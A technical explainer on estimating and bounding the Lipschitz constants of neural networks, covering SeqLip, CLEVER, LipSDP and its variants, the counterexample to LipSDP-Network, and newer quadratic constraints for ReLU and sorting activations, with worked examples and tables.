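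Scaman and Virmaux also calculate how much SeqLip could improve on the product bound in an ideal case, where each matrix has one singular value far larger than the rest and the main directions of neighbouring layers are random and independent. If u is the main output direction of one layer and v the main input direction of the next, the bound is multiplied by the largest absolute value that the sum of dᵢuᵢvᵢ can take over the slopes dᵢ. This maximum is reached by keeping all the products uᵢvᵢ of one sign and removing the others. For wide layers it tends to 1/π, about 0.32, so four hidden layers would reduce the product bound by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. The calculation concerns only the SeqLip bound, although Luo and colleagues present it as an approximation of the Lipschitz constant itself.

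The gain shrinks quickly as the other singular values grow relative to the first. If the second singular value of each matrix is a tenth of the first, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem guarantees only that the product bound can be multiplied by about 0.54 per hidden layer. If it is half of the first, the theorem guarantees no improvement. For the nine-layer network in the table, SeqLip is 7.8 times smaller than the product bound, compared with almost 30,000 times in the ideal case. It is still 144 times the grid-search value. SeqLip lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000 for a convolutional network of the same depth trained on handwritten digits, and from 36 million to 5.45 million for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier.

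The AlexNet figure is not a proven bound. Trying every combination is impossible for layers with hundreds of neurons, so Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy version that adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. They also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum below the true one, which makes the factor too small. For example, f(x) = ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−4x) has Lipschitz constant 4, which is the maximum of |3d₁ − 4d₂| over slopes d₁ and d₂ between 0 and 1. If the ascent starts where 3d₁ is larger than 4d₂, it climbs to d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0 and stops there with the value 3. The greedy result was within 1% of the exact maximum where Scaman and Virmaux could compute both, but they could do so only for small layers.

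In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues compared SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet bound with their semidefinite program, LipSDP, on digit classifiers with five hidden layers, and found that LipSDP gave the tightest bounds. They concluded that its bounds nearly match the true constants because the bounds are close to ‖Wₘ⋯W₀‖₂, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm is a lower bound on the formal constant, but it can exceed the true one. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The comparison therefore shows only that LipSDP came close to the formal constant.

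### Estimates from sampled gradients

Sampling gives only a lower bound, and searching harder does not always bring it much closer to the true constant. In the nine-layer network, the largest gradient at the data points was 10.0, while simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, found only 5.8 and the grid search found 17.1.

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tries to estimate the part that the samples miss. For a classifier, let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If g equals 3 at an input and its local Lipschitz constant around that input is 6, no perturbation smaller than 3/6 = 0.5 can make the rival win, provided that the region extends at least that far. CLEVER estimates the local constant in three steps:

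1. It draws batches of random points near the input and computes the gradient norm of g at each point.
2. It keeps the largest norm from each batch.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and takes the distribution's upper end-point as the constant.

The third step relies on a theorem of extreme value theory. Suitably rescaled maxima of many independent draws can approach only three families of distributions, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit. It suits gradient norms because they cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues ran the method on large image classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3, and the scores were consistent with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

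The fitted end-point is above all the sampled maxima but can be above or below the true constant. If it is too low, CLEVER reports a safe radius that is too large. Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats it, calling it a soundness problem. Suppose a function on an interval of length 1 is flat except for a ramp that takes up 1% of the interval and rises by 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but 100 random samples have a 37% chance of all missing the ramp. The sampled slopes are then all zero, so a curve fitted to them cannot reveal the ramp.

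Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, choose the sample points adaptively. Their algorithm divides the input region into boxes and scores each box by the largest gradient norm found there plus an uncertainty bonus. The bonus grows with the variance of the norms in the box and shrinks as the box receives more samples. The algorithm draws each new sample from the box with the highest score and occasionally cuts that box in half.

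The statistical guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, where Nazarov and colleagues state that the estimate converges to the true constant and its bias disappears. They give no rate of convergence, so it is unknown how likely the estimate is to be within 10% of the truth after 100,000 samples. Their argument also assumes that the algorithm never stops sampling any part of the region, which the scoring formula does not ensure for ReLU networks. If the first eleven samples in a box all fall on the same linear piece, their variance is zero and so is the bonus. The algorithm then does not return to that box while another box has a larger maximum, even if the first box contains a small, steeper piece.

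The method was tested against the exact algorithm LipMIP on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. With one hidden layer of 8 neurons, the estimate from 5,000 samples was within 0.007% of the exact value. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the estimate from 150,000 samples was 21% too low with uniform sampling and 17% too low with adaptive sampling. These are the best of five runs. On that network, LipMIP computed the exact value in 6 seconds, while adaptive sampling took 45. On the other four networks, adaptive sampling found practically the same value as uniform sampling and was usually slower.

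LipSDP's bound was 31% to 37% above the exact value on the three networks that LipMIP could solve. Nazarov and colleagues do not state how they reconciled LipSDP's ℓ2 norm with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms that LipMIP mainly handles. For a network with five hidden layers of 8 neurons, LipMIP ran out of time, LipSDP gave 429 and both sampling methods gave 94. Nazarov and colleagues describe the LipSDP bound as 356% too high, but they calculated this figure by treating their sampled value as exact. If 94 and 429 refer to the same norm, the true constant could be anywhere between them.

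## How does semidefinite programming tighten the bound?

The product bound uses only the fact that the activations never increase distances. This is also true of the absolute value |t|, whose slopes are −1 and 1. If |t| replaces tanh in the small network, with the same weights and biases, the output has slope −2 for every x between −1 and 1, so the product bound of 2 is exact for that network. A bound below 2 for the tanh network must therefore use the fact that the slope of tanh is never negative.

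LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines both slope limits for every neuron with all the weight matrices in one semidefinite program.

### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs x and y, and write Δx for their difference. The input to neuron i then changes by Δzᵢ = wᵢΔx, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W₀. The bias cancels. Write Δhᵢ for the change in the neuron's output. If the slopes lie between α and β, then Δhᵢ lies between αΔzᵢ and βΔzᵢ, which is the same as

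(Δhᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(Δhᵢ − βΔzᵢ) ≤ 0.

For slopes between 0 and 1, this becomes the single quadratic inequality Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0, which enforces both slope limits. If Δzᵢ = 2, for example, an output change of 1.5 is allowed because the left side is 0.75, but changes of 3 and −1 are not because both make it −3.

The goal is to prove that ‖W₁Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², because √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. It is enough to find non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one per neuron, for which

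‖W₁Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢΔhᵢ(wᵢΔx − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δh.

When Δx and Δh come from two real inputs, every term of the sum is non-negative, so the first two terms must add up to at most zero, which is the inequality to be proved. The sum is needed because the condition must also hold for combinations of Δx and Δh that no network could produce. For example, when Δx = 0 and Δh ≠ 0, ‖W₁Δh‖² can be positive, and only the negative terms −2λᵢΔhᵢ² can offset it.

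The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the entries of Δx and Δh, so the condition says that a certain symmetric matrix is negative semidefinite. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the matrix for general slope limits is

| | Δx | Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | −2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI | (α + β)W₀ᵀT |
| Δh | (α + β)TW₀ | −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ |

The matrix's entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, apart from the constant W₁ᵀW₁. Minimising ρ under this constraint, with all λᵢ ≥ 0, is therefore an SDP. For slopes between 0 and 1, the top-left block is −ρI and the factor α + β is 1.

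A single neuron shows how the choice of multiplier affects the bound. For f(x) = 2·tanh(3x), the matrix has rows (−ρ, 3t) and (3t, 4 − 2t), where t is the multiplier. It is negative semidefinite if t > 2 and ρ ≥ 9t²/(2t − 4). The bound √ρ is 7.5 with t = 2.5 and 6.93 with t = 8. The best choice, t = 4, gives 6, which is the true Lipschitz constant (2 × 3).

### The small network by hand

In the small tanh network, W₀ is the column (−1, −1) and W₁ is the row (−1, 1). With the same multiplier t for both neurons, the matrix has rows

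(−ρ, −t, −t), (−t, 1 − 2t, −1) and (−t, −1, 1 − 2t).

For the vector (0, 1, −1), the quadratic form equals 4 − 4t, so t must be at least 1. For vectors of the form (a, b, b), it equals −ρa² − 4tab − 4tb², which is never positive exactly when ρ ≥ t. Every vector is the sum of a multiple of (0, 1, −1) and a vector of the form (a, b, b), and the cross terms vanish, so these two conditions are sufficient. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1, which gives a LipSDP bound of 1, compared with a true constant of 0.9335 and a product bound of 2.

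At t = 1 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side of the condition simplifies to −(Δx + Δh₁ + Δh₂)². This is never positive, so anyone can check the bound without trusting a solver.

Different multipliers for the two neurons would not tighten the bound. Setting Δx = 1, Δh₁ = −1 and Δh₂ = 0 gives the first neuron slope 1 and the second slope 0. Both neurons' quadratic terms are then zero, whatever their multipliers, so the condition reduces to 1 − ρ ≤ 0.

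### Why a gap remains

The same argument works for any network. For any slopes dᵢ between 0 and 1, setting Δhᵢ = dᵢwᵢΔx makes each neuron's term λᵢdᵢ(1 − dᵢ)(wᵢΔx)², which is never negative. The condition therefore requires ‖W₁DW₀Δx‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for every such choice of slopes, so LipSDP's bound is never below the formal Lipschitz constant. In the small network, the bound must allow for slopes of 1 and 0 together, a combination that no input produces.

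The biases rule out this combination, but they cancelled in the first step. If the small network's biases are −b and b instead of −1 and 1, its Lipschitz constant is 0 for b = 0 and about 0.999 for b = 2, while the LipSDP bound is 1 for every b. With tanh or ReLU, biases can be chosen to bring the slopes at a given input arbitrarily close to any on/off combination. The formal constant is therefore the smallest bound that is valid for all biases, and no method that uses only the weights can safely return less.

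LipSDP's bound can also exceed the formal constant. The triangle network, ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂), has true and formal constants of √2 ≈ 1.41. By symmetry, using one multiplier t for all three neurons is optimal. The vector with Δx = 0 and Δh = (1, 1, 1) gives 9 − 6t ≤ 0, so t ≥ 3/2. Vectors in which the entries of Δh sum to zero give ρ ≥ 3t/2. The smallest ρ is therefore 9/4, and the bound is √(9/4) = 1.5.

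Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, explain this excess for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In such a network, finding the formal constant means choosing a sign for each neuron, +1 for on and −1 for off. Their relaxation replaces each sign with a higher-dimensional unit vector, and each product of two signs with the inner product of the two vectors. In the triangle, at least two of the three signs must be equal, but three unit vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which raises the squared constant from 2 to 9/4.

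Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP is the dual of this relaxation. The dual is a minimisation problem whose feasible values are all upper bounds on the relaxation's maximum, and here the two optimal values are equal. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, both programs gave the same values. A theorem by Nesterov implies that LipSDP's bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the formal constant. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that achieving a smaller factor for the underlying matrix problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee is unlikely. For deeper networks, they only conjecture that LipSDP is hard to improve.

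### Several hidden layers

With more layers, each neuron still contributes one quadratic inequality, which links its output to the outputs of the layer before it. Let Δhₖ now be the vector of changes in hidden layer k, and Tₖ the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. For three hidden layers and slopes between 0 and 1, the matrix is

| | Δx | Δh₁ | Δh₂ | Δh₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δx | −ρI | W₀ᵀT₁ | 0 | 0 |
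| Δh₁ | T₁W₀ | −2T₁ | W₁ᵀT₂ | 0 |
| Δh₂ | 0 | T₂W₁ | −2T₂ | W₂ᵀT₃ |
| Δh₃ | 0 | 0 | T₃W₂ | −2T₃ + W₃ᵀW₃ |

This matrix is block-tridiagonal, meaning only blocks on or directly beside the diagonal can be non-zero. A positive lower slope limit adds terms to the diagonal blocks but leaves this pattern unchanged.

The whole matrix has to be negative semidefinite, so the choice of T₂ affects which T₁ and T₃ are possible. The program therefore accounts for misalignment across the entire network, whereas SeqLip treats each hidden layer separately.

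The construction also extends to other architectures, because a skip connection only changes which variables appear in an inequality. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives the matrix for a residual layer Hx + Gφ(Wx). For the function x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, the matrix has rows (1 − ρ, t − 2) and (t − 2, 4 − 2t). Setting t = 2 leaves only the condition ρ ≥ 1, so the bound is 1, which is exact. Adding the bounds of the two branches, as AutoLip does, gives 1 + 2 = 3.

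### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

LipSDP-Neuron, the variant described so far, has one multiplier for each hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one for each hidden layer, so Tₖ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For 500 layers of 100 neurons, this reduces the number of multipliers from 50,000 to 500. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, with multipliers for pairs of neurons, but Pauli and colleagues found a counterexample where its bound is invalid.

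LipSDP-Neuron applies the inequality Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0 to each neuron separately, which confines Δh to a box with opposite corners at 0 and Δz. LipSDP-Layer uses only the sum of these inequalities, a weaker condition that confines Δh to the ball whose diameter is the segment from 0 to Δz. The ball contains the box and touches it at the corners.

With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer computes the exact maximum over this ball, because relaxing a problem with a single quadratic constraint of this kind does not change its optimal value. The ball has centre ½Δz and radius ½‖Δz‖₂. The bound is therefore at most ½(‖W₁W₀‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₀‖₂), the Combettes–Pesquet bound.

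LipSDP-Layer is also at least as tight as the product bound for any number of layers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives multipliers that satisfy the LMI with √ρ equal to the product of the spectral norms. These multipliers are equal within each layer, so both variants allow them. For the small network, they correspond to t = 2 and ρ = 4. Lowering t to 1 allows ρ to fall to 1, which halves the bound.

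The Layer variant can be much looser when the neurons in a layer have very different scales. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = (ReLU(10x₁)/10, ReLU(x₂)).

The factors of 10 cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. In the Neuron variant, the best multipliers are 0.01 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, and they give a bound of 1. A shared multiplier must be greater than 0.5 because of the second neuron, but any such value is far too large for the first. The best shared value is 0.505, which gives a bound of 5.05.

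| Network | True constant | Formal constant | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tanh network | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle network | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Network with factors of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 10 |

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's function. It doesn't change the LipSDP-Neuron bound either, because the neuron's multiplier can be adjusted to compensate. Rescaling can change the LipSDP-Layer bound, however, so rescaling the neurons before computing that bound sometimes makes it tighter.

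### What the solver has to do

Standard SDP solvers such as MOSEK use interior-point methods. They keep the constraint matrix strictly inside the allowed region with a penalty that grows without limit towards the boundary, and gradually weaken the penalty as they approach the optimum. This usually takes a few dozen steps, almost regardless of problem size, so the computation required for each step limits how large a problem they can solve.

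Let N be the number of rows of the LipSDP matrix, which equals the number of inputs plus the number of hidden neurons. At each step, a general-purpose solver factorises or inverts an N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ arithmetic operations and requires storing on the order of N² numbers. The inverse is usually dense, even if the original matrix is mostly zeros. The solver also solves a linear system with one unknown for each of the p multipliers, which takes on the order of p³ operations and requires storing on the order of p² numbers.

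The Layer variant needs almost no computation for the second task, but the first takes as much as in the Neuron variant because the matrix is just as large. The Layer variant is therefore faster, but by much less than one would expect from the number of multipliers.

At a fixed width, N grows in proportion to the depth, so doubling the depth of a deep network multiplies the computation in each step by roughly eight. This growth is polynomial, whereas doubling the depth squares the number of on/off combinations that an exhaustive search must try. Syed and Hu describe LipSDP's bounds as the tightest that come with a polynomial-time guarantee for activations with slopes between 0 and 1.

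Polynomial growth can still be too fast. For 50,000 hidden neurons, a single dense N × N matrix takes at least 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, and a solver needs several such matrices. Fazlyab and colleagues note that LipSDP can handle convolutional networks if the user writes each convolution as an ordinary weight matrix, but these networks quickly reach 50,000 neurons. A single layer with 32 channels of 28 × 28 pixels has 25,088.

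### The experiments of 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP with MOSEK on a nine-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy above 97%. On these classifiers, the Neuron variant of LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet method.

Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope to the left of zero, gave larger bounds than ReLU in classifiers with three hidden layers trained to 97% accuracy. For fixed weights, raising the lower limit on the activation's slope cannot loosen LipSDP's bound, so the increase must come from the different weights that training produced.

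They measured computing time on two series of networks, one of growing width and one of growing depth.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 1,500 neurons | 82 s | 59 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 20 s | 3 s |
| 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 87 s | 26 s |
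| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 708 s | 216 s |

As the number of neurons doubles from 1,500 to 3,000, the time rises by a factor of 8.9 for the Neuron variant and 8.1 for the Layer variant, close to the factor of 8 expected from cubic growth. At that rate, LipSDP-Neuron would need more than a month for a single hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, even with enough memory.

The network with 500 hidden layers also has 50,000 hidden neurons, but computing its bound took only 12 minutes because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into sub-networks of five layers instead of solving one program for the whole network. They computed a bound for each sub-network and multiplied the bounds together. The sub-networks are all the same size, so the total time grows only in proportion to their number. Separate processors can also work on them in parallel.

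The product of the pieces' bounds is a valid Lipschitz bound for the same reason that the product bound is, and it has the same weakness, since it doesn't account for misalignment between the layers on either side of a cut. Splitting the small tanh network at its hidden layer gives √2 · √2 = 2, which loses the entire gain from LipSDP. The 500-layer network consists of 100 pieces, and if each piece's bound were 10% too high, the product would be too high by a factor of almost 14,000. The timings are therefore little evidence of whether a useful bound can be computed for a network that deep. Splitting by layers also doesn't help when a single layer is too wide.

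### LipSDP since 2019

*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) still calls LipSDP the state of the art for global Lipschitz bounds. Recent applications use it on networks of moderate size. For example, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies it to a network that controls heating and cooling, because LipSDP gives a tighter bound than the product of the spectral norms.

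*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies LipSDP to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid. Besides computing the usual bound, it bounds the network's sensitivity to only those inputs that a particular equipment failure affects. To do this, LipSDP needs only the columns of W₀ for those inputs. The resulting bound can be smaller than the one for all inputs, and LipSDP's constraint matrix has fewer rows.

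The size of the semidefinite program remains the main obstacle. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reports that LipSDP's matrix grows with depth and that computing time and memory both become a problem for deep networks. It lists first-order solvers, which need much less memory than interior-point methods, among the alternatives. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces the single large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which avoids the accuracy lost by multiplying the bounds of sub-networks.

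## Can constraints that couple neurons be trusted?

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron returns a bound of 1, because it allows one neuron to be on while the other is off. An inequality that links the two neurons could rule this out. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore added constraints on pairs of neurons to their semidefinite program. They described the result, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate of LipSDP's three variants. However, its constraints do not always hold, so the number it returns can be far below the true Lipschitz constant.

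### How the pairwise constraints work

LipSDP's inequality for a single neuron, Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0, relates the change in its output to the change in its input. LipSDP-Network adds an inequality of the same form for the difference between two neurons:

(Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)[(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)] ≥ 0.

Each pair of neurons gets its own non-negative multiplier λᵢⱼ, which adds the term λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ to the matrix T, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. T is no longer diagonal. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 5,050 multipliers, and one with 50,000 has more than a billion.

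In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), both neurons have the same input, so Δz₁ = Δz₂ and the inequality becomes −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0. This forces Δh₁ = Δh₂, so the output never changes and the bound correctly drops to zero.

But the program doesn't use the biases, so it gives the same bound of zero for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). That function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

### The counterexample

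Pauli and colleagues disproved the claim with the small tanh network, whose true constant is 0.9335. Its input weights are (−1, −1) and its output weights are (−1, 1). Take T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then W₀ᵀT = 0, because the two input weights are equal. W₁ᵀW₁ happens to equal T, so the lower-right block −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ is −T. The full LipSDP matrix has rows

(−ρ, 0, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −1),

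and its quadratic form is −ρΔx² − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)². This is never positive, however small ρ is. LipSDP-Network would therefore accept 0.001, or any other positive number, as a Lipschitz bound.

When x moves from 0 to 1, the inputs of both neurons fall by 1, and the pairwise constraint wrongly requires their outputs to fall by equal amounts. The first neuron's input goes from −1 to −2, where tanh is nearly flat, and its output falls by 0.20. The second neuron's input goes from 1 to 0, and its output falls by 0.76. The network's output changes by the difference, 0.56.

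Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the fully coupled program gives values almost equal to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. In the small network, both the program's value and this norm, ‖W₁W₀‖₂, are 0, but the slope at x = 1 is 0.929 in size, so the program's value is wrong. Fazlyab and colleagues also coupled random pairs of neurons in a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and found that computing time grew quadratically. Extra multipliers can only lower the program's minimum, whether or not the inequalities behind them are true, so a smaller result is not evidence of greater accuracy.

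### The faulty step

The pairwise idea is sound for a single input to the network. Two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂ apply the same activation φ, so the points (z₁, φ(z₁)) and (z₂, φ(z₂)) both lie on the graph of φ. The line through them has a slope between 0 and 1.

A Lipschitz bound, however, concerns the changes between two inputs. The change in one neuron, (Δzᵢ, Δhᵢ), is a point on a copy of the graph shifted so that the neuron's starting point is at the origin. Fazlyab and colleagues correctly note that every shifted copy passes through the origin and keeps the same slope limits. They then apply a lemma that assumes a single function for all neurons. But neurons that start at different values have different shifted copies, and a line between points on two different curves can have any slope.

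Pauli and colleagues also give an example with ReLU. The inputs of the two neurons are (0, 1) in one case and (−1.5, 0) in the other. The first neuron's input differs by 1.5 between the cases, but its output is 0 in both. The second neuron's input and output both differ by 1. This gives Δz = (1.5, 1) and Δh = (0, 1), so the line between the points (1.5, 0) and (1, 1) has slope −2. The lemma's matrix expression, which counts the pair's term twice, is

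2 · (0 − 1) · [(1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)] = −3.

The paper prints −2 for this value. The slip is harmless, because any negative value refutes the lemma.

Coupling remains useful when all neurons share a reference point. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists coupled matrices of this kind among the known valid constraints for ReLU. Those constraints compare the neurons' inputs and outputs with zero, and they help to prove that a feedback loop settles to rest. A Lipschitz bound must hold for every pair of inputs, so the neurons have no common reference point.

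### What remains valid

The proof still holds when T is diagonal, because each inequality involves only one neuron. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer both use a diagonal T, so the counterexample does not affect them. Pauli and colleagues restated the LipSDP theorem with T restricted to diagonal matrices.

These later papers also avoid constraints that couple neurons. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use only separate multipliers, although Fazlyab was the first author of the original paper. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) say they chose a diagonal T to avoid the counterexample. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states its lemma on slope-restricted activations for diagonal matrices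 only.

The error also affects Chordal-LipSDP, the decomposed version of the program. Xue and colleagues list all hidden neurons in order and couple those at most τ places apart, so τ = 0 is LipSDP-Neuron. They learned of the counterexample after publication and added a footnote saying that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. Their analysis of the matrix's sparsity does not depend on the faulty lemma. They also write in the footnote that the original LipSDP claim has since been amended, but at least one available version of the 2019 paper still contains the faulty lemma.

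### Valid constraints for ReLU

Valid constraints that ignore the biases cannot lower the bound below the formal Lipschitz constant. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP-Neuron's bound is at most about 25% above that constant, so valid coupling can lower it by at most about 20%. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), coupling cannot lower the bound at all.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out every quadratic constraint that holds for the changes in a layer of ReLU neurons between two inputs. They fix which neurons are on at each input. Each neuron's input is then a known sign times a non-negative number, and its output is either that number or zero. With n neurons, the constraint becomes a quadratic form in 2n non-negative numbers, and the form must be non-negative for all values of those numbers.

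A matrix with this property is copositive, which is a weaker condition than being positive semidefinite. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is copositive because all its entries are positive, but it is not positive semidefinite. A constraint is valid exactly when its matrix is copositive for all 4ⁿ combinations of on and off neurons. The coupled constraint of 2019 fails this test for some combinations, including the ReLU example above.

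Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard (co-NP-complete), so Vahedi Noori and colleagues require each matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with non-negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so the resulting bound is still proven.

The network used to test the method has three inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons, a hidden layer of one neuron, and two outputs. The product bound for its weights is 2.53.

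| Constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier per neuron | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| The same, plus a new pairwise constraint | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs was also 1.1817, so the complete set gives the true constant to four decimal places. The norm of the Jacobian with all three neurons on is 1.1817 too, so this is also the formal constant. The bound is about 6% tighter than LipSDP-Neuron's but takes 12 times as long to compute.

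The time would grow quickly with more neurons, since three neurons have 64 on/off combinations and 20 have about a trillion. This growth is expected because the exact complete set can bring the bound arbitrarily close to the formal constant of any ReLU network, and computing that constant is NP-hard. The bound can get this close because, for any √ρ above the formal constant, the inequality to be proved, ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², is itself a valid quadratic constraint once it includes a large enough penalty for vectors that violate the network's linear equations.

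The pairwise constraint in the table's second row is much cheaper. For any two neurons,

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δh₁Δh₂ ≥ 0.

If both inputs change in the same direction, so do both outputs, and neither term is negative. If the inputs change in opposite directions, Δh₁Δh₂ is at least Δz₁Δz₂, so the left side is at least Δz₁² + Δz₂². The proof uses only the slope limits, so the constraint also holds for tanh. The constraint did not improve the bound in the test, nor does it for the triangle network, where the bound stays at 1.5 and the formal constant is 1.41. Vahedi Noori and colleagues suggest searching the complete set for other constraints that take little compute.

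### Activations that sort their inputs

Coupling is more useful for activations that process several neurons together. GroupSort divides a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin because it returns the larger and the smaller value. These activations rearrange values without shrinking them, which makes them popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. Each output depends on the whole group, so LipSDP's inequality for single neurons does not apply.

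MaxMin can be rewritten with ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

LipSDP then gives a bound of √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1. The two ReLUs have opposite inputs, so only one can be on at a time. LipSDP allows both to be on, in which case the input change (1, 0) would produce the output change (1, 1).

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, replace the single-neuron inequality with two facts about each group:

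- Sorting never increases distances, so ‖Δz‖² − ‖Δh‖² ≥ 0.
- Sorting preserves the sum of the group's values, so (ΣΔzᵢ)² − (ΣΔhᵢ)² = 0.

The multiplier for the first fact must be non-negative, while the multiplier for the second can have either sign because that fact is an equation. Both facts concern the changes between two inputs, as a Lipschitz proof requires.

A small example shows the value of the second fact. The function max(2x₁, x₂) + min(2x₁, x₂) equals 2x₁ + x₂, so its Lipschitz constant is √5 ≈ 2.24. The first fact alone gives a bound of √8 ≈ 2.83, the same as the product bound, while the second gives exactly √5. A similar pair of facts covers Householder activations, which reflect a group's values across a learned plane when they lie on one side of it. For these activations, the unchanged quantity is the part of the vector parallel to the plane instead of the sum.

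The experiments used MaxMin networks trained on handwritten digits to more than 96% accuracy. The table gives the results in the ℓ2 norm. Each sampled value is the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random points.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Sampled | New constraints | MaxMin rewritten with ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| 4 × 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
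| 7 × 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 17 × 64 | 524 | 22,842 | – | 84,384 |

For the smallest network in the table, trying every combination of sorted and unsorted pairs gives 37.8, so the new bound is 2% above the best value possible without using the biases. In the deeper networks, rewriting MaxMin with ReLU gives a looser bound than multiplying the spectral norms. With 17 hidden layers, the new bound is about a quarter of the product bound but 44 times the largest sampled gradient.

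For MaxMin, the new program needs no more multipliers than LipSDP-Neuron, one per neuron. On networks with one hidden layer, it took three to seven times as long as the ReLU version (160 seconds compared with 23 for 64 neurons, for example). With seven hidden layers of 64 neurons, it was faster, taking about 2 minutes compared with 24.

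## How does chordal sparsity make the computation smaller?

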